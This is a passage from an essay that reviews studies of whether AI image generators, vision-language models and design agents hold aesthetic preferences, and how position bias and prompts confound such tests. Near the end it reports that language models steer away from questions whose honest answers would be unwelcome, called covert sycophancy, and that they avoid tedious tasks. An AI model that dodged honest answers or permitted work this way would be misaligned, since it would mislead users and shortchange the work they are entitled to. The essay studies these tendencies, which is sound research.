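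The late switches between motifs also fit this account. Suppose that in each round, a run producing lighthouses has a 1 in 200 chance of switching to cathedrals, and a run producing cathedrals has a 1 in 400 chance of switching back. Most runs would look settled at round 100, and some would switch a few hundred rounds later. In the long run, cathedrals would appear in two-thirds of the rounds because their captions are less likely to lead elsewhere, without either model ever comparing a cathedral with a lighthouse.

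Only the first picture is made from the starting prompt. Each later picture is made from a caption of the previous one, so any detail the caption leaves out is lost, and the generator has to fill in something else. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) misleadingly describes this as the system forgetting its prompt.

Dogan and colleagues show how much information can be lost when a photograph is captioned and then redrawn from the caption. In one of their collections of real photographs, 59% of the happy people were women. After one round of captioning and redrawing, 92% were. The captions mostly said "the person" and rarely mentioned gender, so the generator had to fill it in. Some of the shift may come from the labelling, because people labelled the original photographs and a vision-language model labelled the new images. The figures are a poor basis for concluding that the generator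 prefers women.

The captioner's instructions may have made the motifs more dramatic. Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms". It might well have described a grey sky as a brooding storm, which the generator would then have drawn. The researchers didn't test a plainer instruction, so we don't know how many of the lighthouses would have appeared in calm weather with one.

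The strongest objection to calling the motifs favourites is that the loop involves no choice. LLaVA only described the pictures and did not rate, compare or reject any, although Hintze and colleagues write that AI systems converge on generic results when they judge their own creative outputs. In a news release from the journal's publisher, which Milton reproduces, Hintze says that creativity requires both making something new and filtering for what is interesting or beautiful, and that AI is currently bad at filtering. That may be true, but this loop can't show it because it had no filtering step.

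Adding a selection step would help show whether the model prefers lighthouses. In each round, the generator could make four pictures from the same caption. One version of the loop would pass on one of the four at random, and another would pass on the one a vision-language model preferred. If the model's picks led to lighthouses no more often than random picks did, lighthouses wouldn't be its favourites. If they led there much more often, the model would have a leaning worth comparing with raters' choices from the same sets of four.

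Researchers should vary the captioning too, for example by running both versions with plain and vivid instructions, and with captions of 50 and 500 words. Motifs that disappear when the captions are plain or detailed come from the captioning. Hintze and colleagues considered longer captions but found that their distance measure can't fairly compare texts of different lengths. People could compare the pictures instead.

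### When the prompt means nothing to the generator

An image generator produces a picture even when it can't interpret the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what the commercial generator Midjourney produces then. They wrote 130 prompts that a user might type but that the system was unlikely to recognise, such as invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They used version 6.1 with its artistic flair setting at zero.

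Many unrelated prompts gave nearly the same picture. The researchers grouped the repeats by eye and found ten of these "default images". One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Others resemble abstract or surrealist paintings.

All 130 prompts used the same seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a picture starts. This probably explains much of the repetition, because when a prompt contains little information, a diffusion model should turn the same noise into much the same picture. When the researchers changed the seed but kept the prompt, they got different default images that shared only some motifs. Lady-Birdhead is therefore at least partly a product of the seed.

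To see whether default images occur in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 Midjourney images that users had made from short prompts, mostly with random seeds. They searched for groups of at least three lookalike images whose prompts had little in common and found 4,715 candidate groups, containing just under 5% of the images. None of the ten default images from the first study appeared, but portraits and dreamlike scenes were common. Different major versions of Midjourney had different sets of defaults, which suggests that training determines them.

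Adding a phrase like "in the style of cubism" changed how a default image looked but kept its motif. Adding familiar words usually removed the motif, because the generator drew what those words described. DanceFlux, the generator tuned on an aesthetic reward, kept producing polished images even when prompted for ugly ones. A look that disappears when the prompt includes almost any recognisable word is a much weaker candidate for a preference than one that persists despite contrary instructions.

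Unrecognised prompts could still be useful to an investigator because they reveal habits that don't show up with ordinary prompts. Some may be the reference model's habits, which the tuning formula subtracts, and others may come from preference tuning. Outsiders can't separate the two for Midjourney, but they could run the same prompts through Krea 2 and Krea 2 Raw and compare the results.

Users don't seem to like default images. In an online survey of 48 people, a default image averaged 2.4 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt. But participants saw the prompts, so they may have rated the default image low only because it didn't match its prompt.

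### Selection without human raters

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture. Visitors picked the ones they liked from a set, the site made random changes to the networks behind them, and the visitors picked again from the new pictures. They could publish the results for other visitors to breed from. The surviving archive contains 9,758 published pictures.

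For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model a description of the site but no goal. In each session, the model chose a published picture to start from or started from scratch. It then chose parents from sets of 15 pictures for 20 generations and published one result. Only other copies of the model rated the published pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each version of the experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times.

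This time there was real choosing, and the choices were narrow. The archives contained dozens of trivial variations on the same form, and fox-like and fishbone-like shapes were especially common in one of them. The model also kept going back to the same few published pictures as starting points. The researchers measured this with an index of how evenly the family tree of pictures branches:

| Who chose | Tree balance |
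|---|---|
| Nobody (random picks) | 0.54 |
| Human visitors | 0.36 |
| Model, standard version | 0.24 |
| Model, with random picks within sessions | 0.28 |
| Model, with the full session in view and a request to explain what is new | 0.35 |
| Model, with 1,000 different personality prompts | 0.48 |

In the fourth version, a random process made all the selections within a session, leaving the model only to choose starting points, publish and rate. The tree was still lopsided. Earle and colleagues conclude that the model "always has a clear favorite" and call this "stubborn favoritism".

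Of all the unsupervised output considered so far, this comes closest to evidence of a preference. But the fifth version suggests that much of the favouritism comes from a lack of memory. In the standard version, the model could see only the current step and the one before it. Someone who forgot every previous visit to a restaurant might order the same dish each time without especially liking it. When the model could see its whole session and had to explain how its picture differed from those already in the archive, the tree was about as balanced as the human one. Because the researchers made both changes together, it isn't clear which mattered.

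The site's design could also have turned a slight preference into what looked like a strong one. When choosing a starting point, the model saw 100 published pictures, including the 20 with the highest ratings and the 20 used most often as starting points. Copies of the same model gave the ratings. A picture with a small early advantage would therefore keep appearing and gaining. Human visitors saw similar lists, but thousands of people with different tastes would favor different pictures.

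A picture's position on the site may also affect which one a model chooses. In Zhu and colleagues' poster study, vision-language models often based their answers on a picture's position instead of its content, and a model that does this could keep choosing whatever the site listed first. Shuffling the 100 pictures would show whether this happens.

A preference should also persist when the setting changes, and at least one of these favourites didn't. When the model could see ten previous steps, it published a huge number of near-photographic views of soda cans from above. The cans appeared in several independent runs at that setting, but were almost entirely absent when the model could see fewer or more steps. The personality prompts also changed the pictures. Given a prompt to search for the dry red of terracotta clay, the model filled part of the archive with nearly identical swatches of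 that colour.

Gemini 3 Pro became even more fixated than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two Qwen models filled their archives with visual noise. Because the models differed, some of the leaning must come from the model and not only from the site. To test whether it amounts to a preference, researchers could put the winning pictures from one archive into a new archive in random order and check whether the same model still returned to them.

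### Variety and repetition in page designs

Design agents also show what a system does by default, because an ordinary brief rarely specifies the layout. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) compared 15 current models on such briefs in *Design Creativity Bench*. The researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design.

The study used 80 tasks, such as designing a dashboard or a settings page, each written for two different kinds of product. The two versions of a task had the same goal and page type but different brands and content. None of the 160 briefs mentioned a visual style. Each model designed one page per brief, for a total of 2,400 pages, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

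A program then gave each pair of pages a similarity score, $S$, from 0 to 1. It cut each page into sections, matched the sections that looked alike, and compared the colour schemes separately. The researchers checked the score against 100 pairs that people had labelled as distinct or similar. When one pair of each kind is picked at random, the similar pair gets the higher score about 85% of the time.

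Let $d_{m,b}$ be model $m$'s design for brief $b$. Originality is the average difference between a model's page and the pages that other companies' models made for the same brief:

$$\text{originality}(m) = \operatorname*{mean}_{b,\;m'}\left[1 - S(d_{m,b},\, d_{m',b})\right]$$

Creative range is the average difference between the same model's pages for the two versions, $b$ and $b'$, of one task:

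$$\text{range}(m) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(b,\,b')}\left[1 - S(d_{m,b},\, d_{m,b'})\right]$$

The researchers also checked each page against a list of things the brief required. A selection of the results:

| Designer | Originality | Creative range | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
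| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human designers | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

Every model met more than 90% of the requirements, so these are mostly competent pages. But they resembled one another more than they resembled human designs, and they changed much less than human designs did when the product changed. Usefulness alone can't explain the similarity, because the human designs varied far more while meeting 98% of the requirements. In a separate exercise, the researchers listed 51 structures that a competent designer could defend for a single brief, a staff permissions screen.

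GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the highest originality score and the lowest range. Its lead in originality over Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol is within the margin of error. Its narrow range is more striking, especially since OpenAI's other two models had the next-lowest ranges.

The two results may be connected. Rusia and colleagues left out comparisons between models from the same company. If OpenAI's three models share a house style that other companies' models lack, that style would raise their originality scores, and applying it to everything would lower their range scores. This trade-off is hard to see in the benchmark's overall score because its measure of variety weights originality nine times as heavily as range. GPT-6 Astra ranks first among the models on the overall score.

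We would also expect high originality and a narrow range from a human designer with a strong personal style. An architect whose houses are all white concrete boxes differs from other architects and repeats herself from client to client, and people might well say she has taste. On these two measures, GPT-6 Astra looks more like her than like a designer who adapts to every client.

The benchmark can't show whether the resemblance goes any deeper. The architect could have built in brick and decided against it, whereas a model may produce the first layout its training makes likely. Nobody asked the models to choose between their usual layout and an equally good alternative, or to try something different. According to Anthropic's guide to front-end design, Claude falls back on safe choices unless users encourage something else, so a different prompt might reduce the repetition.

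The human figures also combine work by several designers, and the study doesn't measure how much any one designer repeats themselves. The two human pages for a task may differ partly because two people made them. The designers adapted references from public galleries, which would have added variety. A fairer comparison would have each designer complete both versions of every task, and it might show that some designers have a range as narrow as GPT-6 Astra's.

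### Finding the part that produces a look

Designers complained about the "Claude aesthetic" soon after Claude Design launched, and Kyle Chayka later wrote about it in the New Yorker in 2026. The look resembles Anthropic's own branding, so it is hard to regard as a taste the model arrived at independently.

A company's branding could get into its model's designs through the training pages, the staff who pick good examples or the system instructions, even if nobody decided that the model should imitate the brand.

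The two Claude models scored below average for originality on Rusia and colleagues' measure, even though people can recognise and name their style. The scoring method may explain this. The researchers trained it to ignore changes in spacing, text size and, in part, lettering, so that it would respond to structure. Frequent use of one typeface would therefore hardly affect the score. People may be recognising Claude's pages by the details that the score leaves out.

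Users can easily attribute an image's look to the wrong part of a system. DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, tended to show farm animals on pasture. A study of its farm pictures found that the pasture came largely from a hidden step that rewrote users' prompts. A user who saw only the pictures might have concluded that the generator itself had a romantic view of farming. Newer systems have since replaced DALL-E 3, and they may depict farms quite differently.

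Investigators can still find the source of a tendency in newer systems by changing one component at a time and checking whether the look remains. For the Claude aesthetic, they could give the same briefs to Claude Design and to the underlying model without the product's instructions. If the look appears only in Claude Design, it comes from the instructions or another part of the product. If it appears in both, it comes from the model, and investigators can then ask whether the model would choose it over alternatives.

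## Choice experiments with pictures, videos and products

Choice experiments give a system options to choose between, which it lacked when it worked unsupervised. Image generators can't compare two finished pictures, so researchers mostly run these experiments on vision-language models. The results apply directly to the models that judge drafts in a generator-evaluator loop, but only indirectly to generators.

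### Asking in both orders

The experimenter shows a model two items, makes it pick one, then swaps their positions and asks again. Because models generate words partly at random, the experimenter also repeats each question. Counting how often the model picks each item gives a ranking.

The swap matters because many models tend to pick the option in a particular position. Suppose a model favours picture $x$ over picture $y$ by $d$ in log-odds, and favours whichever picture comes first by $b$. Its log-odds of picking $x$ are $d+b$ when $x$ comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second. Averaging the two gives $d$, which removes the effect of position.

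Counting wins is less exact. With $d=0.4$ and $b=2$, the model picks $x$ 92% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, or 54% overall, compared with 60% without the position effect. A strong position effect therefore makes a preference look weaker than it is, but doesn't reverse it.

A model that always gives its likeliest answer will pick the same picture in both orders only if $d$ is larger than $b$. This may explain an odd result in the poster study by Zhu and colleagues, where the vision-language models that followed position most often also agreed best with the designers when the models picked the same poster in both orders (rank correlation 0.94 across the six models). A strong position effect filters out the pairs that were close and leaves those in which one poster was obviously better.

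Researchers differ over how to treat pairs where the model picks the same position after the options are swapped. Zhu and colleagues counted them as ties. *Visual Persuasion* (2026), which tests how edits to pictures of hotels and products change models' choices, marks them as inconsistent so that they can be discarded or analysed separately. Discarding them leaves only the stronger preferences, which can make a model look more decisive than it is.

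Repeating a question with the images in the same order measures how much of the answer is chance. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) showed several models each pair of images three times. Claude's overall preference varied in 1.27% of trials, and another model's in 10.48%. But a model that always picks the left-hand image would never vary. Two such models would also agree on every pair if both saw the images in the same order, so agreement between models is weak evidence of shared preferences unless the test also swaps the order.

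Even a careful ranking leaves things out, since a forced choice doesn't let the model refuse both items and a ranking hides cycles.

### Ranking 278 music videos

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, applied the method to K-pop. They collected 278 official music videos by 14 girl groups and paired each video only with others by the same group, which gave 2,998 pairs. Each model judged every pair five times in each order, for a total of nearly 30,000 judgements per model. The models saw the videos without sound and received no titles, view counts or chart positions. The researchers tested 28 configurations of models from five families, with up to 38 billion parameters, and ran most of the models both with and without a written reasoning step.

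To measure agreement within each group of videos, they used Kendall's $W$. If $m$ models each rank $n$ videos, add up the ranks that each video receives to get its total, $R_i$. When the models agree, some totals are very low and others very high. When they don't, the totals all end up near the average, $\bar{R}$. Kendall's $W$ scales this spread to run from 0 to 1:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

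If two models rank three videos identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, and $W$ is 1. If their rankings are exactly opposite, every total is 4 and $W$ is 0.

Wang and colleagues also had six configurations of audio models rank 373 songs by the same groups. The models agreed much more about videos than about songs, but the $W$ values are hard to compare directly because the number of models affects them. Rankings drawn at random would give a $W$ of about $1/m$, which is 0.17 for six models and 0.04 for 28. If there are no ties, $W$ converts into the average correlation between two models' rankings:

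$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

| | Videos, 28 configurations | Songs, 6 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $W$ across the 14 groups | 0.470 to 0.769 | 0.137 to 0.427 |
| $W$ expected from random rankings | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Average correlation between two models | 0.45 to 0.76 | −0.04 to 0.31 |

The lowest score for songs is therefore no better than chance. Some of the disagreement comes from the reasoning version of the audio model Qwen3-Omni. Its rankings correlated slightly negatively with those of every other configuration, including the standard version of Qwen3-Omni (−0.09), so the two versions don't share a taste in songs.

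A group's best-ranked songs were rarely the ones with its best-ranked videos. The average correlation between an audio model and a video model was 0.06. When the researchers first averaged the rankings within each medium, the groups' correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.48, with a mean of 0.16. Correcting for disagreement among the audio models would raise that mean only to about 0.22. Only Twice had a statistically significant correlation ($p=0.007$), and it would not be significant after a strict correction for testing 14 groups.

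A weak link between preferences for songs and preferences for their videos isn't evidence against taste, since a person can love a song and dislike its video. Different models judged the songs and the videos, so the comparison also can't show whether any one model's taste carries over from sound to pictures.

### Why the models agree about videos

Part of the agreement may come from the instructions. Each model had to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan of the group, and to consider things such as choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value. A model that ranked the videos by production value was following its instructions. The experiment therefore measures judgement of quality at least as much as preference.

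Shared origins probably contribute to the agreement too. Of the 28 configurations, 12 are InternVL3.5 in six sizes, each with and without reasoning, and models from the same family agreed strongly. Family seems to matter less among people. The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* found that genetically related people's ratings of images were only slightly more alike than those of unrelated people. Different model families also agreed with one another, but they may have learned from many of the same images and captions, and even from what fans wrote about particular videos. The prompt gave no titles and told the models not to guess them, but it named the group, and a famous video may be easy to recognise.

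The models may also have learned a taste that people share. They could then agree with each other more than people do, because a model trained on many people's data could learn something closer to their average taste, and average ratings correlate far more strongly than individual ones. According to *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's beauty ratings of the same photographs had an average correlation of only 0.40, while the average ratings of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.976. Averaging alone can produce this increase. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, the average ratings of two groups of 61 people will correlate at 0.976.

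The K-pop models do seem to agree with each other more than people would. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* compared each viewer's ratings of films with the average of the other viewers' ratings. For films of dance, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.43. By the same measure, the K-pop models would score roughly 0.75. The comparison is rough because the films were different, and the viewers reported their own reactions whereas the models had a list of criteria. The models may agree more because they learned an average taste, or because they share a bias that people don't have.

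The models may instead agree because some videos are visibly better made. Wang and colleagues compared the combined ranking with YouTube views about a week after release, for 64 videos by three groups. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for Twice and 0.36 for Ive, and only aespa's remained significant after correction. Views depend heavily on marketing and how famous the group was at the time. A big budget can pay for both advertising and better camera work, so the models could predict views without sharing the viewers' taste.

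The study included no human ratings. Researchers could add them by showing people the same silent videos and asking for the same judgements. They could also use videos released after the models finished training, which would rule out memory of fans' opinions. If the models still agreed with one another on those videos but not with the people, they would probably share a bias.

None of these results could show a preference peculiar to one system, because $W$ measures only how much the models agree. A model with unusual taste would lower it. Evidence of such a taste would have to come from the differences between that model's ranking and the others', but noise and mistakes also produce differences. The ten judgements per pair would show whether these differences are repeatable. They would be more convincing evidence of taste if they also followed a pattern. Suppose one model ranks plain studio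 sets higher than the others do for seven of the groups. If it does the same for the remaining seven, it has a leaning the others lack.

### Products on a shelf

In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) tested more directly whether a model's choices stay the same when the scene changes. They wanted to know whether vision-language models could stand in for shoppers in market research. In one experiment, they showed models a picture of a shelf holding 12 products of one kind, such as soft drinks, and asked which one the model would put in its basket. Each product had a letter from A to L. The main results come from three commercial models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

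With 12 options, there are too many possible orders to test them all. The researchers used 12 arrangements in which every product stood once in every position, and ran the letters forwards, backwards or at random. This let them divide each choice into three parts:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\alpha_j+\gamma_j+\delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k+\gamma_k+\delta_k}}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability of choosing option $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of its letter, $\gamma_j$ is the effect of its position, and $\delta_j$ is the effect of the product itself.

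Depending on the model, the letter A multiplied the odds of a choice by 2.3 to 8.8 compared with an average letter. The models also favoured the top shelf over the bottom one by 0.66 to 1.18 in log-odds, whereas people choosing from shelf photographs favour it by 0.11. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Claude and Qwen switched to the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

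These effects can grow when the options differ little. On shelves of identical blank packs, labelling a pack A multiplied the odds of Qwen choosing it by about 13, compared with 2.3 for product photographs. This is a problem for tests of aesthetic preference, because they deliberately use options that are equally correct and useful. An investigator who finds a consistent choice in such a test should first suspect the letter or the position.

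After removing the letter and position effects, Kim, Baek and Lee checked whether the product preferences stayed the same when they changed the scene. They corrected the correlations for noise, so a value near 1 means that the preferences matched as closely as the noise allows. Estimation error can push it above 1. Some of the results were:

| Compared with front-view photographs | Qwen3.8-Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
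|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at an angle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Letters M to X | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Reworded question | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Upside down | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Quarter turn | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Coloured boxes with product names | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Text list | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| No letters, answer by product name | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Across seven changes of scene or wording, including mirror images and added price tags, 17 of the 21 corrected correlations were above 0.9. Unlike repeating an identical question, these changes gave the models different pixels or words, so a high correlation is evidence that the preferences don't depend on the exact input. The evidence is strongest for Qwen, whose preferences were the most reliable. Claude's corrected correlation for the quarter turn was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.85, but the uncorrected correlation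 was only about 0.57.

The correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.75 when coloured boxes or a text list replaced the photographs. The researchers infer that pack images affect the models' preferences beyond the effect of the product names. That's likely, but appearance may not account for the whole drop. In the last row of the table, the photographs stayed the same and the models answered with a product's name instead of its letter, yet the correlations fell about as far. On the disposition view, a preference should hold when the answer format changes, and these held only partly.

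A model may also prefer a product for reasons other than its looks. The models' preferences persisted to some extent when they saw only a text list, so a good part of those preferences depends on what the product is. The models also chose the right product on 90% to 96% of shelves when the prompt named a specific need, such as something to check for a fever. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, they shifted sharply towards cheaper products, although price had made little difference before.

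The prompt also told the models that they were shoppers, so they may have been predicting what a typical shopper would buy, which would fit the proxy view. The shelf experiment had no human choices of the same products, so it can't show whether the models' product preferences differ from people's. To isolate the effect of looks, researchers could show each drink in each can design equally often and test whether a model keeps choosing the same design.

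### Ratings of beauty, emotion and the body

When researchers have human judgements of the same images, they can look for disagreement. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi) uses an earlier study in which 511 people in Japan rated photographs, with at least 12 people for each of 347 photographs. They rated beauty from 1 to 9, picked their three strongest emotions from a list of 32, and clicked on a map of the body to show where they felt something. The researchers put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were frontier models in June 2025 but are well behind current ones.

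The models' average beauty ratings closely followed the human averages but were 1.3 to 1.4 points higher. This difference isn't a preference, because adding the same amount to every picture's score never changes which of two pictures scores higher. On average, the models' combined rating was closer to the human average than one person's rating was, but this comparison is less informative than it seems because averages tend to be close to each other.

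People and models mostly linked beauty to the same emotions. Pictures that scored high on joy, satisfaction and admiration also scored high on beauty, while those that scored high on disgust and confusion scored low on beauty. But awe and entrancement had a strong positive link with beauty in every model and no significant link in people. People also linked surprise and sympathy with less beauty, whereas the models linked them with more beauty or showed no relationship.

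Some of this may come from how the questions were asked. People named only their top three emotions, while the models scored all 32. An emotion that people rarely name in their top three will have little measurable link to anything, even if they often feel it mildly.

People and models differed more in their answers about the body. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen. The models didn't, and they reported less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. The researchers suggest that people seldom put such sensations into words, so models have little text to learn from. They also note that Anthropic's published training principles for Claude included favouring answers least likely to imply having a body and disfavouring answers that imply preferences or feelings. A model trained this way might deny having a preference even when its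 choices show one.

Ratings of individual pictures matter more than these averages for judging whether a model has independent taste. A model might, for example, consistently rate foggy landscapes higher than its general tendency to give high ratings would predict. The study doesn't test for such patterns.

### How steady people's taste is

Expecting a machine's preferences to be steadier than a person's would be unfair. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) had people of different ages rank paintings and photographs of faces and landscapes. Rankings were most stable in early to middle adulthood, but the researchers describe overall stability as "rather low".

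In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, by the same three researchers as the work on emotions, thirty people rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, then rated 45 of them again more than two weeks later. An AI predictor learned from each person's other ratings and an interview. Its predictions differed from the first ratings by about 0.55 points on average, less than people's own second ratings did. The participants were all in their twenties and 25 of them were men, so the size of the difference may not be the same for other people.

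The result doesn't prove that anyone's taste changed, because a good enough predictor can beat people at matching their own earlier ratings even if their taste stays the same. Suppose a person has a constant opinion of each picture, and each rating adds some random error. A perfect predictor of that opinion would miss the first rating only by that rating's error, but the difference between the person's first and second ratings would include the errors from both. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this difference is typically $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the predictor's miss. To separate drift in taste from random error, researchers could repeat the ratings after an hour, a month and a year, since only drift should grow with the interval.

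Researchers also use repeated ratings to estimate how much of a person's taste is their own. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* credits the psychologist Hönekopp with the method, which assumes that people won't agree with others more than they agree with themselves. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applies it to judgements other than beauty. When people rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ones and at 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all of the stable part of their judgements was shared. For ratings of dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for private taste.

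The review *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that differences in individual taste commonly explain at least half the variance in judgements of beauty. How much people agree depends on what they are judging. In earlier research cited in the study of dance films, the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks.

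### How stable a machine should have to be

The method for finding private taste gives absurd results when applied directly to machines. A fixed network set to give its most likely answer repeats itself almost perfectly, so any disagreement with other judges counts as private taste. For example, a program could assign each image file a fixed, arbitrary number and prefer the image with the higher number. It would always agree with itself and agree with other judges only by chance, so the method would count its taste as entirely private.

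Changing one pixel would scramble the program's choices, so a fairer test makes changes that shouldn't matter instead of repeating the same question. A person who rates a picture again after two weeks is in a different mood and has seen other things in between. The closest equivalents for a model are a reworded question, a different crop, another way of answering or an unrelated conversation beforehand. Researchers could show people the same pairs of pictures twice, two weeks apart, and require the model to be at least as consistent across these changes as people are over time. Requiring near-perfect consistency would hold the model to a standard that people don't meet.

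The model's choices should also predict what it chooses among new pictures. In the study of repeated ratings, the researchers predicted each participant's 45 test ratings from the average of the other 29 people's ratings. Most of the AI predictors that had information about the individual did better than this average, which suggests that the participants had tastes of their own. Researchers could run the same comparison on a model by recording its choices among a few hundred pictures, then checking whether those choices predict its next ones better than human raters' judgements do.

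When participants tried to predict one another's ratings, they usually erred towards their own, even though they had seen 255 of the other person's. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in a model by asking it to predict the ratings of many people with very different tastes. If its errors always favoured muted colours, that could reveal a leaning that the model doesn't express when asked directly. To check that the model wasn't just guessing the average taste, they would need to include people whose average taste leans away from muted colours.

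An aesthetic scorer with a systematic error could pass all of these checks. For instance, the LAION predictor would still score realistic paintings above Picassos after small changes to the images, and its past scores would predict its scores for new paintings better than many people's judgements would.

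## Choice experiments with language models and their lessons

An investigator who finds a stable choice still has to ask whether the test or the training produced it. The most careful attempts to find out are experiments in which language models choose between written tasks and outcomes. These experiments are relevant here because design agents are language models.

### Making models do what they choose

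In most studies of this kind, a model only states what it would choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models perform the task they picked. (This is not the team that had models rank K-pop videos.) They tested 20 language models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, in three forced-choice experiments. Each time, the model wrote A or B on the first line and then started the task. The researchers randomised the order of the options and added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to remove the effect of position.

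One experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. The model could do a short or a long version of the same task, such as 40 temperature conversions or 80. The long version always had twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals, sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve to the chance of picking the short version:

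$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_2 T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the average length of the short version's output, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. A model counts as averse to tedium if its curves for tedious tasks lie above its curves for creative ones, so a general preference for short answers doesn't count. Most models showed this aversion, and the gap between the curves tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance ($p=0.10$).

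In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions. The researchers let models choose what to write about, then had a language model invent a question that each text could answer. For instance, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions over all nine categories of real ones. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low with all 20 models. A model typically picked its favourite category over its least favourite about 97% of the time.

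The models also avoided questions if the asker would not welcome an honest answer. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the pooled score corresponds to about a 14% chance that a model would pick a question it labelled "high" on this feature over an otherwise similar one it labelled "low". Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model picks a different question without flattering anyone.

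The last experiment used 180 work assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Technical and scientific work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models agreed less about these assignments than about the questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors of the economy, compared with 0.79 for categories of question.

In economics experiments, people have more reason to choose honestly when they will receive what they pick. Requiring a language model to do the task it picks is meant to have the same effect. It's less clear that this works, because the model writes the letter of its choice before doing any of the task and has no memory of the task afterwards. Giving models the same pairs of options with and without this requirement would show whether it changes their choices.

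### Whether training explains the preferences

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them, and suggest that AI systems have "private" preferences much as individual people do. They argue that companies want models that will do boring work and so wouldn't have trained them to avoid it. Developers also reward coding far more than musing about abstract topics, yet the models choose the musing. Wang and colleagues also see nothing obvious in training that would make a model dislike real estate.

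The finding on unwelcome truths supports this argument only weakly. The researchers suspect that it comes from training on human feedback, which once taught models to flatter and may now teach them to avoid awkward questions. If so, the raters' judgements explain the preference even though no developer wanted it, as the proxy view would predict.

Tedium aversion may have a simpler explanation too. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones have answers that someone can check. A model that gets 99% of conversions right will finish 80 without a mistake about 45% of the time, and 160 only about 20% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers could therefore teach a model to pick the shorter list. But more capable models showed more aversion even though they should make fewer mistakes, which weakens this explanation. Testing the models on dull work that they never get wrong, such as copying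 out a list, would help settle whether it is right.

The leisure questions also differ from the real ones in several ways. A question about what makes fungi special is harmless, invites an explanation and has no unwelcome answer. The models favoured all of these features in questions that people had written, so some of their preference for leisure questions may come from favouring these features.

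More broadly, training can produce a preference that no objective specifies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the words that reward models scored highest during their training. The reward model built on Google's Gemma ended up favouring "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility", while the one built on Qwen favoured "Create", "Learning" and "help". Tuning a model with the Gemma-based reward model might well encourage contemplative writing, even if its developers never asked for it.

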